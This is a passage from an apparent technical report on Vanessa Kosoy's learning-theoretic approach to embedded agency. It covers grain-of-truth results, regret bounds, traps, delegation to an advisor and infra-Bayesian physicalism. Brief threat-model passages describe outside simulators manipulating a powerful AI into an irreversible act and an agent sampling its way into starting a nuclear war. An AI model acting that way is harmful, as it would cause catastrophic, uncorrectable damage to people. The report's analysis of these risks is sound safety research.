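However, a dualistic agent can learn to cooperate on exactly the same schedule. It only needs to give a 10% probability to an environment that copies its action, then believe that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. That belief is physically false but fits everything the agent sees, like the belief of Kosoy's learner that taking one box makes the money appear. Meulemans and colleagues find a high prior for such an environment harder to justify. The difference may be smaller than they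 suggest, since "the other player copies me" is also a very short hypothesis, and Wyeth and Hutter chose copying because it is so simple.

The rule that makes the twins cooperate is a form of evidential decision theory, so it should also recommend paying in XOR blackmail.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

The agent has a grain of truth only if some universe on its list contains the agent itself, its beliefs and any similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this in two ways. One extends reflective oracles. The other uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which reports whether a single mixture of programs, given the history so far, assigns a probability greater than p to the next bit being 1. The programs in the mixture can consult the oracle too, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists.

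The new oracle handles programs that never finish better than a reflective oracle, which may assign their missing probability to either output arbitrarily. The inductor leaves that probability out. But all agents must share a prior as well as an oracle, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before acting. They can't plan over an unlimited future, but they can look further ahead as time passes.

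If an agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe (a "grain of truth"), its predictions about its world and itself converge to the truth. The usual logarithmic limit on a Bayesian learner's errors applies, so with a prior weight of one in a million, the total prediction error over the agent's life is at most about 20 bits.

Meulemans and colleagues then prove that such agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens, but they may be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

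Being in an equilibrium of this kind guarantees nothing about an agent's reward. Suppose an agent sits beside a button that would pay it a dollar a day, but believes that pressing it would be disastrous. It never presses the button, so nothing contradicts the belief, and it perfectly predicts everything it does observe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies an equilibrium of this kind.

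They also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which the agents agree on how the others would respond to a change of policy. They prove convergence to it only for repeated games in which all the agents start with the same beliefs and see every move.

The gap is closely related to the five-and-ten problem. To avoid dividing by zero, the agent must give every possible action a nonzero probability, which it can easily do by including a universe that behaves at random in its beliefs. When the agent considers an action it almost certainly won't take, it shifts probability to universes in which it would take that action. It may then be working out what happens to an agent built quite differently, like the agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it.

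Planning a fixed number of steps ahead can cause a further problem. An agent that does this, and relies on predictions of its own behaviour for later steps, can fail to approach the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even with a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a case, which disproves an earlier conjecture about a self-predicting version of AIXI. Agents that keep increasing how far they look ahead avoid this failure.

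### Learning only part of the other player

An imprecise hypothesis lets Alice avoid the loop without an oracle, because her list of hypotheses doesn't need to include Bob's policy. In the coin game, she can use the hypothesis that the payoffs are as stated and Bob may do anything. She can guarantee an average of zero by tossing her coin, so an algorithm with low regret will earn at least about that much in the long run. The same is true of Bob. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, both averages must approach zero, which is what each would earn in equilibrium.

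This works in every two-player game where the players' interests are directly opposed, because in those games the best payoff a player can guarantee equals the equilibrium payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same hypothesis guarantees Alice only 1 per round, which she gets by defecting.

Alice can do better if Bob's behaviour has some regularity that she can exploit. One hypothesis is that Bob cooperates whenever Alice cooperated in the previous round, and may do anything otherwise. If she always cooperates, she gets 2 a round after the first. If she alternates, in the worst case she gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5. So an agent that learns this hypothesis is guaranteed about 2 a round however complicated Bob is, even if he is modelling Alice with far more computing power than she has.

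The hypothesis needs only two states, one for each move Alice could have made last, and she can always get from one to the other. Kosoy's theorem about worlds without traps therefore applies to it. But the theorem helps only if the hypothesis is true, and nothing ensures that Bob will behave this way. If both players are learners and neither finds such a regularity in the other, each may get only 1.

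The general guarantee excludes little, as a standard result in game theory called the folk theorem shows. When players are patient enough, almost any achievable payoffs above what each can guarantee alone are possible in some equilibrium of the repeated game. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, both meet the general guarantee. Alice can secure her 1 by learning the rules of the game, without learning anything about what Bob wants.

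### Cooperation between agents that reason alike

Douglas Hofstadter used "superrationality" to mean cooperating in the belief that the other player reasons the same way and will therefore make the same choice. Kosoy was unsure about this case in 2019.

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate without learning. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose two such programs meet, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Neither program simulates the other, which avoids the regress. The same theorem explains why the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the five.

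Kosoy's copying program avoids the regress differently. It always has an answer available, so two such programs can simulate each other for as long as the game lasts without either having to finish.

Both constructions rely on a designer who picks a cooperative program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. A theory of learning would have to explain why agents end up with the better outcome.

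Demski thought it reasonable to require agents that use the same algorithm to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without making it worse for another. Kosoy did not expect every group of good agents to reach such an outcome. She asked what counts as "the same algorithm", how robust the cooperation would be and whether it would make the agents do worse in other situations. She wasn't sure that rationality should require such cooperation, but agreed that it was worth studying.

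Meulemans and colleagues give one answer to the question of what counts as the same. They measure how strongly an agent's beliefs link its own policy π to the environment ν, which contains the other players:

S = log [ w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

If the agent assigns a probability of 1/8 to a policy, 1/8 to an environment, and 1/16 to the pair, the pair is four times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. S is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, or 2 bits. S allows for degrees of similarity, and the agents don't need to see each other's code. But S depends on the agent's prior, so two agents can disagree about how alike they are. A high S also doesn't always change what an agent predicts.

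In the twin example, the outcome also depends on the prior. Agents that start with a prior of 10% end up cooperating and those that start with 4% never do, though both pairs have accurate beliefs about what they see. The 2023 version of Kosoy's agenda gives exact copies a single policy to choose for every role they play, so they would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This settles the case of exact copies by definition, but she has no comparable theorem for agents that are merely similar.

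### What this means for Kosoy's claim

Reflective oracles weaken Kosoy's premise that embeddedness always shows up as non-realizability. An agent with a suitable oracle can have a true hypothesis about a world that contains it and its peers, so being part of the world rules out realizability only when the agent's computing power is also limited. This is only a small correction to her argument on AXRP, which was about what an agent can compute.

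The same results support Kosoy's broader claim that these puzzles belong to learning theory. Meulemans and colleagues use a prior, Bayesian updating and a convergence theorem from 1962. They present their treatment of self-prediction as an alternative to an unformalized theory of what would happen if one's own algorithm gave a different output. Their dualistic agent, which has no notion of being part of the world, also learns to cooperate with its twin.

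But Meulemans and colleagues' theorems are about accurate prediction, and an agent can predict perfectly while it ignores the button beside it. Kosoy's demand for a regret bound would exclude that agent whenever pressing the button is safe and the agent's hypotheses include one in which it is safe. Meulemans and colleagues also expect that any version running on a real computer will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain. Kosoy's imprecise learners are designed for that situation, but in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma they have no guarantee of a payoff above 1 per round unless the other player is predictable in a useful way.

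## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of regret bounds

Kosoy's required regret bound rules out the agent that ignores a button that gives reward, but only if pressing the button is safe. If the button gives reward under one of the agent's hypotheses and does lasting harm under another, no policy has low regret under both.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent must press button A or button B on the first step of a game that lasts T steps, and it presses A with probability q. In world X, pressing A gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on, and pressing B gives 0 on every step. In world Y, the rewards are swapped.

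| | Regret after pressing A | Regret after pressing B | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| World X | 0 | T | (1 − q)T |
| World Y | T | 0 | qT |

The agent has seen nothing when it chooses, so q is the same in both worlds. The two averages add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over a million steps, every policy loses at least 500,000 in one of the worlds, and a longer game doesn't reduce the loss per step.

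This proof doesn't depend on how the agent reasons or how much it can compute. It also covers infra-Bayesian agents, because an ordinary environment is a special case of a law.

The problem is that the agent doesn't know where the trap is. If X were the only hypothesis, the agent would press A and have no regret. Not every irreversible change is a trap. When a critic objected that the second law of thermodynamics makes the whole world irreversible, Kosoy answered that a trap is an action that makes the agent lose long-term value it could have kept. If nobody can avoid the heat death of the universe, an action isn't a trap just because heat death follows it.

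In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy describes two common ways to avoid the problem. Some theorists assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Under that comparison, an agent that ruins itself in the first episode still has low regret in the second, because even the best policy would then do badly. Neither approach suits surgery or the control of a spaceship, unless a simulator captures everything that matters.

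Random exploration makes things worse. If an agent acts at random on 1% of steps, and one action in ten is fatal, its chance of surviving 5,000 steps is below 1%.

### Cliffs and long memories

The real world has plenty of traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives jumping off a cliff as an example and adds that other agents create traps because they have memories.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice can always win back a Bob who responds only to her last move. Suppose instead that Bob chooses his move for all later rounds based on Alice's first move. One kind of Bob cooperates from then on if she cooperated and defects from then on if she defected. Another kind does the reverse. After the first round, Alice can get 3 a round by defecting if her opening made Bob cooperate, but only 1 if it made him defect. Whichever opening she chooses, there is one kind of Bob against whom she gets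 2 a round less than she could have for the rest of the game. Erasing Bob's memory would undo the damage, but Kosoy notes that this makes the usual theory fail in other ways.

Traps are also a bigger problem for Emmy than for Alexei, because the world can destroy her or change her program. In 2018, Kosoy proposed treating any such event as a move into a state the agent can't leave. The state's value would be how well the world goes on without the agent. She admitted that it wasn't obvious how an agent could learn to anticipate these events, since it can't use what it learns from experiencing one.

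### The best bet is hard to compute

A Bayesian can handle the two buttons by pressing the one that is more likely to be good. An agent that gives X a probability of 90% presses A and expects to earn 0.9T. So one could drop regret bounds and ask only that an agent do as well as possible on average over its prior, but it is difficult to find the policy that does this.

Posterior sampling works well enough when there are no traps. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates on what it sees and draws again. For a short list of small environments, this approaches the best Bayesian average with a manageable amount of computation. The method fails when there are traps, because the agent is likely to eventually draw a hypothesis whose best policy leads it into one.

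In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy asked whether some other fast method could succeed, and would not have been very surprised by either answer. A reply more or less settled the question by showing that the problem is NP-hard, even if the environments involve no chance. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.

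A puzzle about a locked room shows the source of the difficulty. A prisoner must set each of 50 switches up or down, once and in order. She has 200 equally likely hypotheses, each naming three switch positions, such as "3 up, 17 down, 40 up". The door opens as soon as she matches any one of the three positions in the true hypothesis. If it is still shut after the last switch, it stays shut forever.

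Planning for any single hypothesis is trivial. With all 200, she must find, among about a quadrillion combinations, the one that opens the door under as many hypotheses as possible. Deciding whether some combination works for every hypothesis is a standard NP-hard problem when the numbers of switches and hypotheses can grow.

The best policy always succeeds if such a combination exists, and succeeds at most 199 times in 200 if not. A fast method that always scored less than half a percentage point below the best policy could therefore tell the two cases apart. In general, the necessary accuracy is one divided by the number of hypotheses, which matches the order of the bound Kosoy reports.

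If the prisoner could start again after each failure, she could test the hypotheses one by one and escape within 200 attempts. Because of the trap, she has to find one plan that works under every hypothesis.

### A password

Regret bounds can also be weak where no mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent has to enter a 40-bit password, one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start. The right one takes it to a state that gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays there, and no other state gives any reward.

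Regret can be high even when there is little to learn and it takes few steps to get from one state to another. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy showed that in bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the information to be learned. In the password game, the password adds only 40 bits to the description of the environment, and someone who knows it can enter it in 40 steps. But an agent that has to guess needs about 550 billion attempts on average.

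A bound of 40 × 40 × √T, for example, allows a regret of 1.6 billion over a trillion steps. In that time the agent can try only 25 billion passwords, about 2% of the possible ones, so it will probably earn nothing and have a regret of nearly a trillion. If the two 40s were raised to a higher fixed power, the bound would still fail for long enough passwords, because each extra bit doubles the number of passwords.

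Kosoy blames the standard here, not the agent. Nobody can find a random password except by guessing, so it is unfair to compare the agent with someone who already knows it. She suggests separating the structure in a description, such as the fact that there is a 40-bit password, from the random detail, such as the password itself. A bound on what she calls epistemic regret could then grow slowly with the amount of structure and much faster with the amount of detail. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents such a bound as a hope, not a theorem.

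The same move removes the regret in the two-button problem. If a fair coin inside the world decides which button is good, there is one environment instead of two. The best policy in that environment averages T/2, and pressing either button achieves this, so the agent has no regret even though it is no better off than before. Ignorance counts toward regret only when the theorist represents it as uncertainty between hypotheses.

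A theorist could average all the environments in the prior into a single environment, and the best Bayesian agent would then have zero regret by definition. Kosoy therefore needs a principled way to distinguish what an agent ought to learn from what it can only guess from its prior. If she based the distinction only on where a bound could be proved, the bound would no longer be a reason to approve of the agent.

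### Steering a civilization

In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy guessed at how humanity has survived its own traps. Children explore a lot while trusting their parents to prevent fatal mistakes, but humanity has no parent. She suggested that people live in a fairly favourable environment, where one person or a small group can't easily ruin everything and many people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. History would then be very roughly like learning in episodes, with each life as an episode. She added that this hypothesis was not encouraging about humanity's chances of surviving AI.

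Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers who proved that reflective oracles exist, objected that people avoid disasters by thinking. Her examples were nuclear deterrence and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Nobody can safely test theories of nuclear winter by starting nuclear wars, and dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime.

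Kosoy thought CFCs fitted her picture, since each generation uses what earlier ones learned. They were also weak evidence against it, because CFCs don't let a small group destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, people acted only after some damage was apparent. As for nuclear war, she wanted to describe worlds in which an agent learns enough from each layer of reality to explore the next safely, so that it knows about a trap before reaching it.

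Taylor found this interesting but doubted that our world is like that. She considered an agent that assigns a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. With posterior sampling, the agent would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it drew a hypothesis. If its beliefs didn't change, it would more likely than not start one within 14 draws. Kosoy expected the agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis before acting on it, but had only a rough idea of how to formalize this.

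Kosoy also put the two buttons to Taylor, with a one-minute time limit so that she couldn't avoid choosing, and asked what assumption would exclude at least one of the two worlds. Taylor wouldn't exclude either world and would instead give up asymptotic optimality, the requirement that, as its horizon grows, an agent approach the best possible performance in every environment it considers. She thought this requirement could apply to bounded optimization problems but not to steering a civilization. She proposed something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior. She thought learning theory might help people choose that prior, but she didn't expect it to produce an algorithm she would trust with big decisions.

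Kosoy gave two reasons for not following her. She suspected that good Bayesian planning was computationally infeasible in general, which the hardness result later supported. She also thought that an agent's success in our world must not be a coincidence. An agent with a simple prior might believe that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, and so never lift the arm and find out otherwise. Early experimenters with electricity and magnetism arguably didn't know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Some optimism therefore seemed to her part of rationality.

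Taylor replied that evolution tries many simple priors and keeps the ones that work, which is why animals have good ones. But she came to agree that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe. Bayesian theory can't prove that one does. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing physics, if physics is simple enough, but she saw no similar argument for limited agents.

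Kosoy also conceded that saying people will know enough by the time they face a trap may only be another way of saying that their prior is learnable.

Taylor also listed features of the world that make traps easier to avoid: physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects of an action stay local and fade, and small things can serve as models of big ones. Kosoy found these reasonable and thought several of them amounted to the world being effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". Neither turned the list into a theorem, and Kosoy's condition is least reassuring about the most capable agents.

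Taylor's argument against regret bounds is sound for choices like the two buttons, because the proof rules out any guarantee. Kosoy is right that maximizing an average over a prior doesn't explain success in the actual world, but the explanation need not be a regret bound. It could be a fact about physics, or partly luck, since only a civilization that has survived can look back on a favourable history.

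### Asking someone who knows

Kosoy's most developed repair is delegative reinforcement learning. On each step, the agent either acts or lets an advisor act in its place, and it sees what the advisor does. The advisor must meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- In every state, it takes some action that is best in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

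The agent has N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It chooses actions by posterior sampling and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

In the two-button problem, an agent that has drawn world X wants to press A. In world Y the advisor would never press A, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses the correct button, and the agent learns from that single observation which world it is in.

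Let H be the agent's horizon, meaning roughly how many steps ahead it cares about. For every hypothesis on the list, Kosoy proved that

regret ≤ C·[N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(t + 1)]^(1/4)·H^(3/4),

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be, and C is a fixed constant. The number of delegations typically grows as H^(1/4). If we ignore everything except H, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations.

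The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. On a row of ordinary slot machines, where every action is safe, someone who pulls arms at random meets both conditions if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to that person would never improve, but Kosoy's agent ends up doing nearly as well as possible with only occasional help.

The factors in the brackets are large, however. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an ε of 10%, and with C = 1 and t = 0, the bound is below the trivial limit of H only for horizons longer than about 92 trillion steps. The theorem also requires finitely many states and hypotheses, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon. Kosoy's *Entropic Regret I* begins work towards a bound that depends on finer properties of the prior than the number of hypotheses, but it covers only deterministic worlds without traps.

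A commenter on the 2018 agenda questioned whether such an advisor could exist. A person who doesn't understand nuclear reactors may act sensibly when left alone, but not when taking over halfway through an AI's plan to build one. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, and the agent would learn to keep one too. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so the agent wouldn't either. She hadn't analysed this formally.

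In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy described her method as making as many simplifying assumptions as necessary while keeping some of the core difficulty, then relaxing them. An earlier version had required the advisor's most likely action to be the best one. Relaxing that requirement is real progress for a machine with human supervisors, but it doesn't explain how humanity avoids traps. Kosoy recognized this when she wrote that an advisor seems to hide the difficulty in a different place.

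### Starting from what is safe

Another proposal replaces the advisor with a set of actions the agent already knows are safe. Exploring these may reveal that other actions are safe, and exploring those may reveal more. For example, a walker at the edge of a frozen lake can measure the ice one step ahead, take the step if the ice is thick enough, and measure again. Theorists would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions it could discover this way, so the walker wouldn't be expected to reach an island without a path it could safely test.

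Kosoy argued that, for a given list of small environments, one can efficiently check whether this process finds enough safe actions for an optimal policy. By contrast, checking whether any method can learn a given prior with traps is NP-hard. She left open what regret bounds one could prove. With a rich prior, an agent can establish only approximately that a new action is safe, since some hypothesis will usually predict disaster. The method also doesn't help with the two buttons, where no first move is known to be safe.

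Kosoy suggests that an individual gets the starting set from other people and a civilization gets it from inborn instincts. For evolution, she suggests physics, because random behaviour rarely does irreversible damage on a global scale.

The idea could also help where mistakes do serious but not permanent harm. Many learning algorithms treat every uncertain option optimistically, because the agent will soon find out if it was wrong. Kosoy proposes being optimistic only when finding out would do little harm, and pessimistic when it would do a lot. This might lead to bounds that, unlike many existing ones, don't depend on the worst mistake possible anywhere in the environment.

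Metacognitive agents might ease the computational problem. Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so the agent can safely experiment on simulations of the worlds it considers possible. It could look for a simpler description of those worlds that makes planning feasible. The prisoner, for example, might notice that a few switches matter under most of her hypotheses. But no amount of simulation would reveal which of two identical buttons is the good one. The proposal is a sketch and has no regret bound.

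Kosoy also lists the option of addressing the hardness result directly, by proving how close a fast algorithm can come to the best Bayesian policy. She considers such a theorem conceivable. Of these repairs, only delegation has a proven regret bound for worlds with traps.

### Whether traps count against the reduction

The two-button proof doesn't favor new foundations, because an agent built on any theory of choice does badly in one of the two worlds. Demski makes an exception similar to Kosoy's when he asks that an agent improve over time as long as nothing kills it first. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open question for the mathematics of real-world agency, but says the question is independent of non-realizability and that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to answer it.

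Traps limit how far embedded agency reduces to learning theory. In the middle version of the claim, solving a puzzle means proving a regret bound. An agent that faces a possible trap and can't safely investigate it has no such bound, and its choice depends on its prior, as in a Newcomb's problem that occurs only once. Delegation restores the bound by giving the agent knowledge it didn't have to take risks to acquire. Even then, the theorem assumes that one of finitely many hypotheses is exactly true, which an embedded agent can't expect.

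The problem of traps is therefore open by this report's standard. It matters especially for embedded agents because they can die, change their own programs or transfer control to a successor, and any of these can be irreversible.

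## The agent's place in the world and goals about things it cannot observe

An agent that can die needs a way to represent a world without itself. The hypotheses in Kosoy's theorems about bandits and decision processes can't do this, because they describe only what the agent will observe after it acts. An imprecise hypothesis can leave some observations open, but it still describes only observations. As a result, the agent judges from its own point of view which worlds are simple, and it can have goals only about what it observes. Kosoy lists these two problems separately from non-realizability.

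### Physics in terms of pixels

In AIXI, a theory is simple only if it gives a short description of AIXI's own observations, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares to the colours on one person's retina. The laws of physics don't refer to retinas, so a theory also needs rules that locate the person in the universe and convert the states of quantum fields into colours. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel call these "bridge rules" and think they are probably longer than the laws.

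The case for preferring simple theories is that the world seems to follow short laws. This case is weaker for a dualistic agent, because it applies the preference to the laws and bridge rules together, and the combination isn't short. Before it has any data, such an agent considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the rules for locating either one are about equally long.

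The extra length adds few mistakes for an ideal Bayesian predictor, which needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to match any thousand-bit theory. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can make far more, as in the password game, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. Even a few mistakes can do great harm.

Kosoy's clearest example is a towel thrown over a robot's camera. One hypothesis the robot could hold is that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, and then electromagnetism doubles in strength. "Every pixel is black" is a short condition when stated in terms of observations. If it adds 20 bits, AIXI gives this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the robot sees before the towel lands can reduce that ratio. If the condition were stated in terms of particles, it would have to include a description of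 the camera. If that took 10,000 bits, the hypothesis would have negligible weight. Credal sets don't solve AIXI's problem as long as the agent still favours laws that are short to state in terms of its observations.

A dualistic agent also can't favour a theory for explaining why the agent exists, since all of its hypotheses take its existence for granted. People count it in evolution's favour that it explains why they exist, and then use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

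Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry, which Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of AXRP. Beings in some other universe might simulate everything a powerful AI on Earth observes and record it somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of a few particles. If this makes the bridge rules 100 bits shorter, the AI will consider the simulation about 10^30 times as likely as ordinary life on Earth. The simulators could make correct predictions for years, then make one false prediction that leads the AI to do something irreversible. Kosoy said the idea seems absurd at first but becomes more convincing with thought.

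Demski and Garrabrant include the underlying problem in their own list of problems. They call it naturalized induction, which means learning models of the world that include the learner. Following Caspar Oesterheld, they describe it as a mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff".

### Caring about what one never sees

Someone may want fewer people to have malaria without ever meeting a patient. AIXI can't have this goal, because its reward is part of what it observes. The obvious repair is to translate the goal. If u(w) is the value of a world w, the agent can instead maximize

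u′(o) = E[u(w) | o],

the expected value of the world given everything it has observed, o.

Suppose an agent can pay for a malaria programme or do nothing, and will see only the receipt. Its prior gives equal weight to a world where the programme prevents 100 cases and a world where it causes 20. Under the translated goal u′, the programme is worth 40 prevented cases in both worlds, so the agent pays and has no regret in either, even though 20 more people get malaria in the second. Paying may have been the best available bet, but the regret bound does not reflect the risk, because u′ has already averaged the two worlds. Kosoy wants guarantees about the world the agent is actually in.

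*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two further reasons why translation fails. First, efficient learning requires assumptions about the goal, and assumptions that are natural for u may not be natural for u′. For instance, the number of people with malaria today depends only on the state of the world today, but an agent's best estimate of it may depend on everything the agent has ever seen. Second, a doctor and a satellite receive different kinds of observations and have no natural prior in common. Their translated goals are therefore functions of different things, and the theory cannot express that both want the same outcome.

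One alternative, which Kosoy has also worked on, is to keep a dualistic agent but define its reward on the hidden states of a model. This makes learning harder, because even in a world without traps, the agent may never find out how well it is doing. The model also restricts what the agent can expect to observe, and there is no reason why the real world should fit a model chosen to express somebody's values.

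### Physics and programs together

Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, deals with both problems by changing what a hypothesis is about. The theory starts from the metacognitive agent, which can run programs and learn from their output. A hypothesis now jointly describes the entire history of the physical universe and the outputs of programs. Different hypotheses can describe the universe in different terms, such as atoms or fields, and none has to mention the agent's senses.

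The theory then has to determine which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose that under some hypothesis a lamp is green with probability 90% if a program outputs 1 and 30% if it outputs 0, and is otherwise red. The two distributions overlap by 30% on green and 10% on red, or 40% in total, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 60%. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, there would be no reason to think the program was running.

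The general version of this test is the bridge transform. A hypothesis is a credal set, or something slightly more general, over pairs (y, x), where y lists an output for every program and x is a possible history of the universe. The transform converts this hypothesis into a set over triples (y, α, x), where α is the set containing y and every other list of outputs that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs a program when all the lists in α agree on its output.

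A triple passes the test only if replacing y with any other list in α still gives a pair that the hypothesis allows. Suppose the hypothesis says that a screen always displays a program's output, and the screen displays 0. If α also contained a list on which the output is 1, the replacement would produce a screen that displays 0 while the program outputs 1. The hypothesis forbids that, so α can't contain such a list, which means the universe is running the program.

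The test needs imprecise hypotheses. A precise hypothesis assigns a definite probability to each output, so moving that probability to a different output always contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy told a reader that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, which are precise, the transform's result is therefore that more or less every program is always running.

### Where the agent is

A physicalist agent finds itself by looking for its own program, which takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. In Kosoy's example, an agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. It supposes that its program, given a red room as input, outputs "raise the left hand", and then supposes that the output is "raise the right hand" instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the agent's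 program with that input, so the agent sees a red room.

This replaces the bridge rules and lets the agent consider worlds in which it doesn't exist. Such worlds have little influence on what it does, because its choices make no difference there, so a theory that explains the agent's existence gains influence over its decisions. Within one history of observations, the number of copies doesn't matter. Kosoy defends this by arguing that there is no obvious point at which two identical servers become one, whether they sit in separate rooms, sit side by side, or are combined in a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors.

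To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows that policy and then takes the worst case that remains. Kosoy and Appel add that the agent is responsible for its response to a memory only if the universe really ran it through each earlier step of that memory. Without this restriction, the agent would have to allow for someone simulating it waking up with a false past, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn. For the same reason, the agent assumes that the computer it experiments on works correctly.

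### Goals about computations

The agent's goals are also about programs, in that its loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent cares about its own program, and might want it to run with the inputs it would receive during a nice bath. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and it wants the universe to run computations of that theory with many diamonds in them.

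All physicalist agents have goals about the same kind of thing, so the doctor and the satellite can have the same goal. An agent can also keep its goal when it discovers that the world is made of something other than it expected. Demski and Garrabrant call the loss of a goal through such a discovery an ontological crisis.

Accepting this account means accepting that such an agent can't prefer a real diamond to a perfect simulation of one. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates a classical one, and a classical universe containing a computer that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy confirmed that the agent can't prefer one to the other. She thinks this may be liberating, since someone who likes trees shouldn't have to care whether the universe is made of strings or quarks. But someone who wants fewer people in the physical world to have malaria, and doesn't care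 about simulations, has a goal that the theory can't express.

### The monotonicity principle

Under the 2021 theory, an agent can want a program to run but can't want a program not to run. Kosoy called this the theory's weirdest and most controversial feature.

The agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. Its description of the universe in terms of quantum fields might be a coarse summary of finer details, which might run additional programs. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if it doesn't get what it wants, and it judges each world by the worst case.

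| | Loss if the agent wants the program to run | Loss if it wants the program not to run |
|---|---|---|
| World that certainly runs the program | 0 | 10 |
| World with no sign of the program | 10, because it may not be running | 10, because it may be running |

An agent that wants the program to run prefers the first world, but an agent that wants to prevent it from running loses 10 either way, so it has no reason to act. One can still write down the second kind of goal, but the agent will behave as if it had the nearest goal that obeys the principle.

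For a selfish agent, it follows that death is the worst possible outcome, that an extra copy of itself never does harm, and that only the copy with the best life counts. People don't seem to be like this, since we can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. It took us centuries to stop thinking of human minds as special, and we may need a separate theory of dualistic agents in a physicalist world.
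- Something is wrong with the mathematics.
- No agent has experienced its own death, so it should give some probability to an afterlife. People who rank death above a terrible life may simply have a prior that makes real death unlikely.
- We should accept the strange consequences.

They also argued that the principle might do little damage in practice. The agent would choose badly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would be limited to those options only after something had already gone terribly wrong.

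Marcus Ogren presented a revision in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) and credited Kosoy with all the mathematics. The new transform assumes, roughly, that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must be. An agent that wants the program not to run then incurs no loss in the world with no sign of it, so the monotonicity principle no longer applies. A hypothesis still can't include the fact that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it.

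Ogren acknowledges that the revision loses a useful property, which is that more information should only narrow the possibilities. Suppose a program has two possible outputs and there is only one possible physical history. If the hypothesis leaves the output completely open, the new transform implies that the program isn't running. Adding the information that the output is 1 makes it imply that the program is running, a possibility it had excluded before. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel considered a simpler repair along the same lines and rejected it because it also lost this property, and they expected the loss to harm learning in some way.

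*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the revision "seemingly satisfactory" in an edit. The revision solves the problem of which goals an agent can have. But Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running and can't confidently learn that one isn't, which would limit any guarantee for an agent that wants to prevent something.

### No regret bounds yet

Nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent. Kosoy told Filan that some very simple bounds should be provable. For example, if a free experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole.

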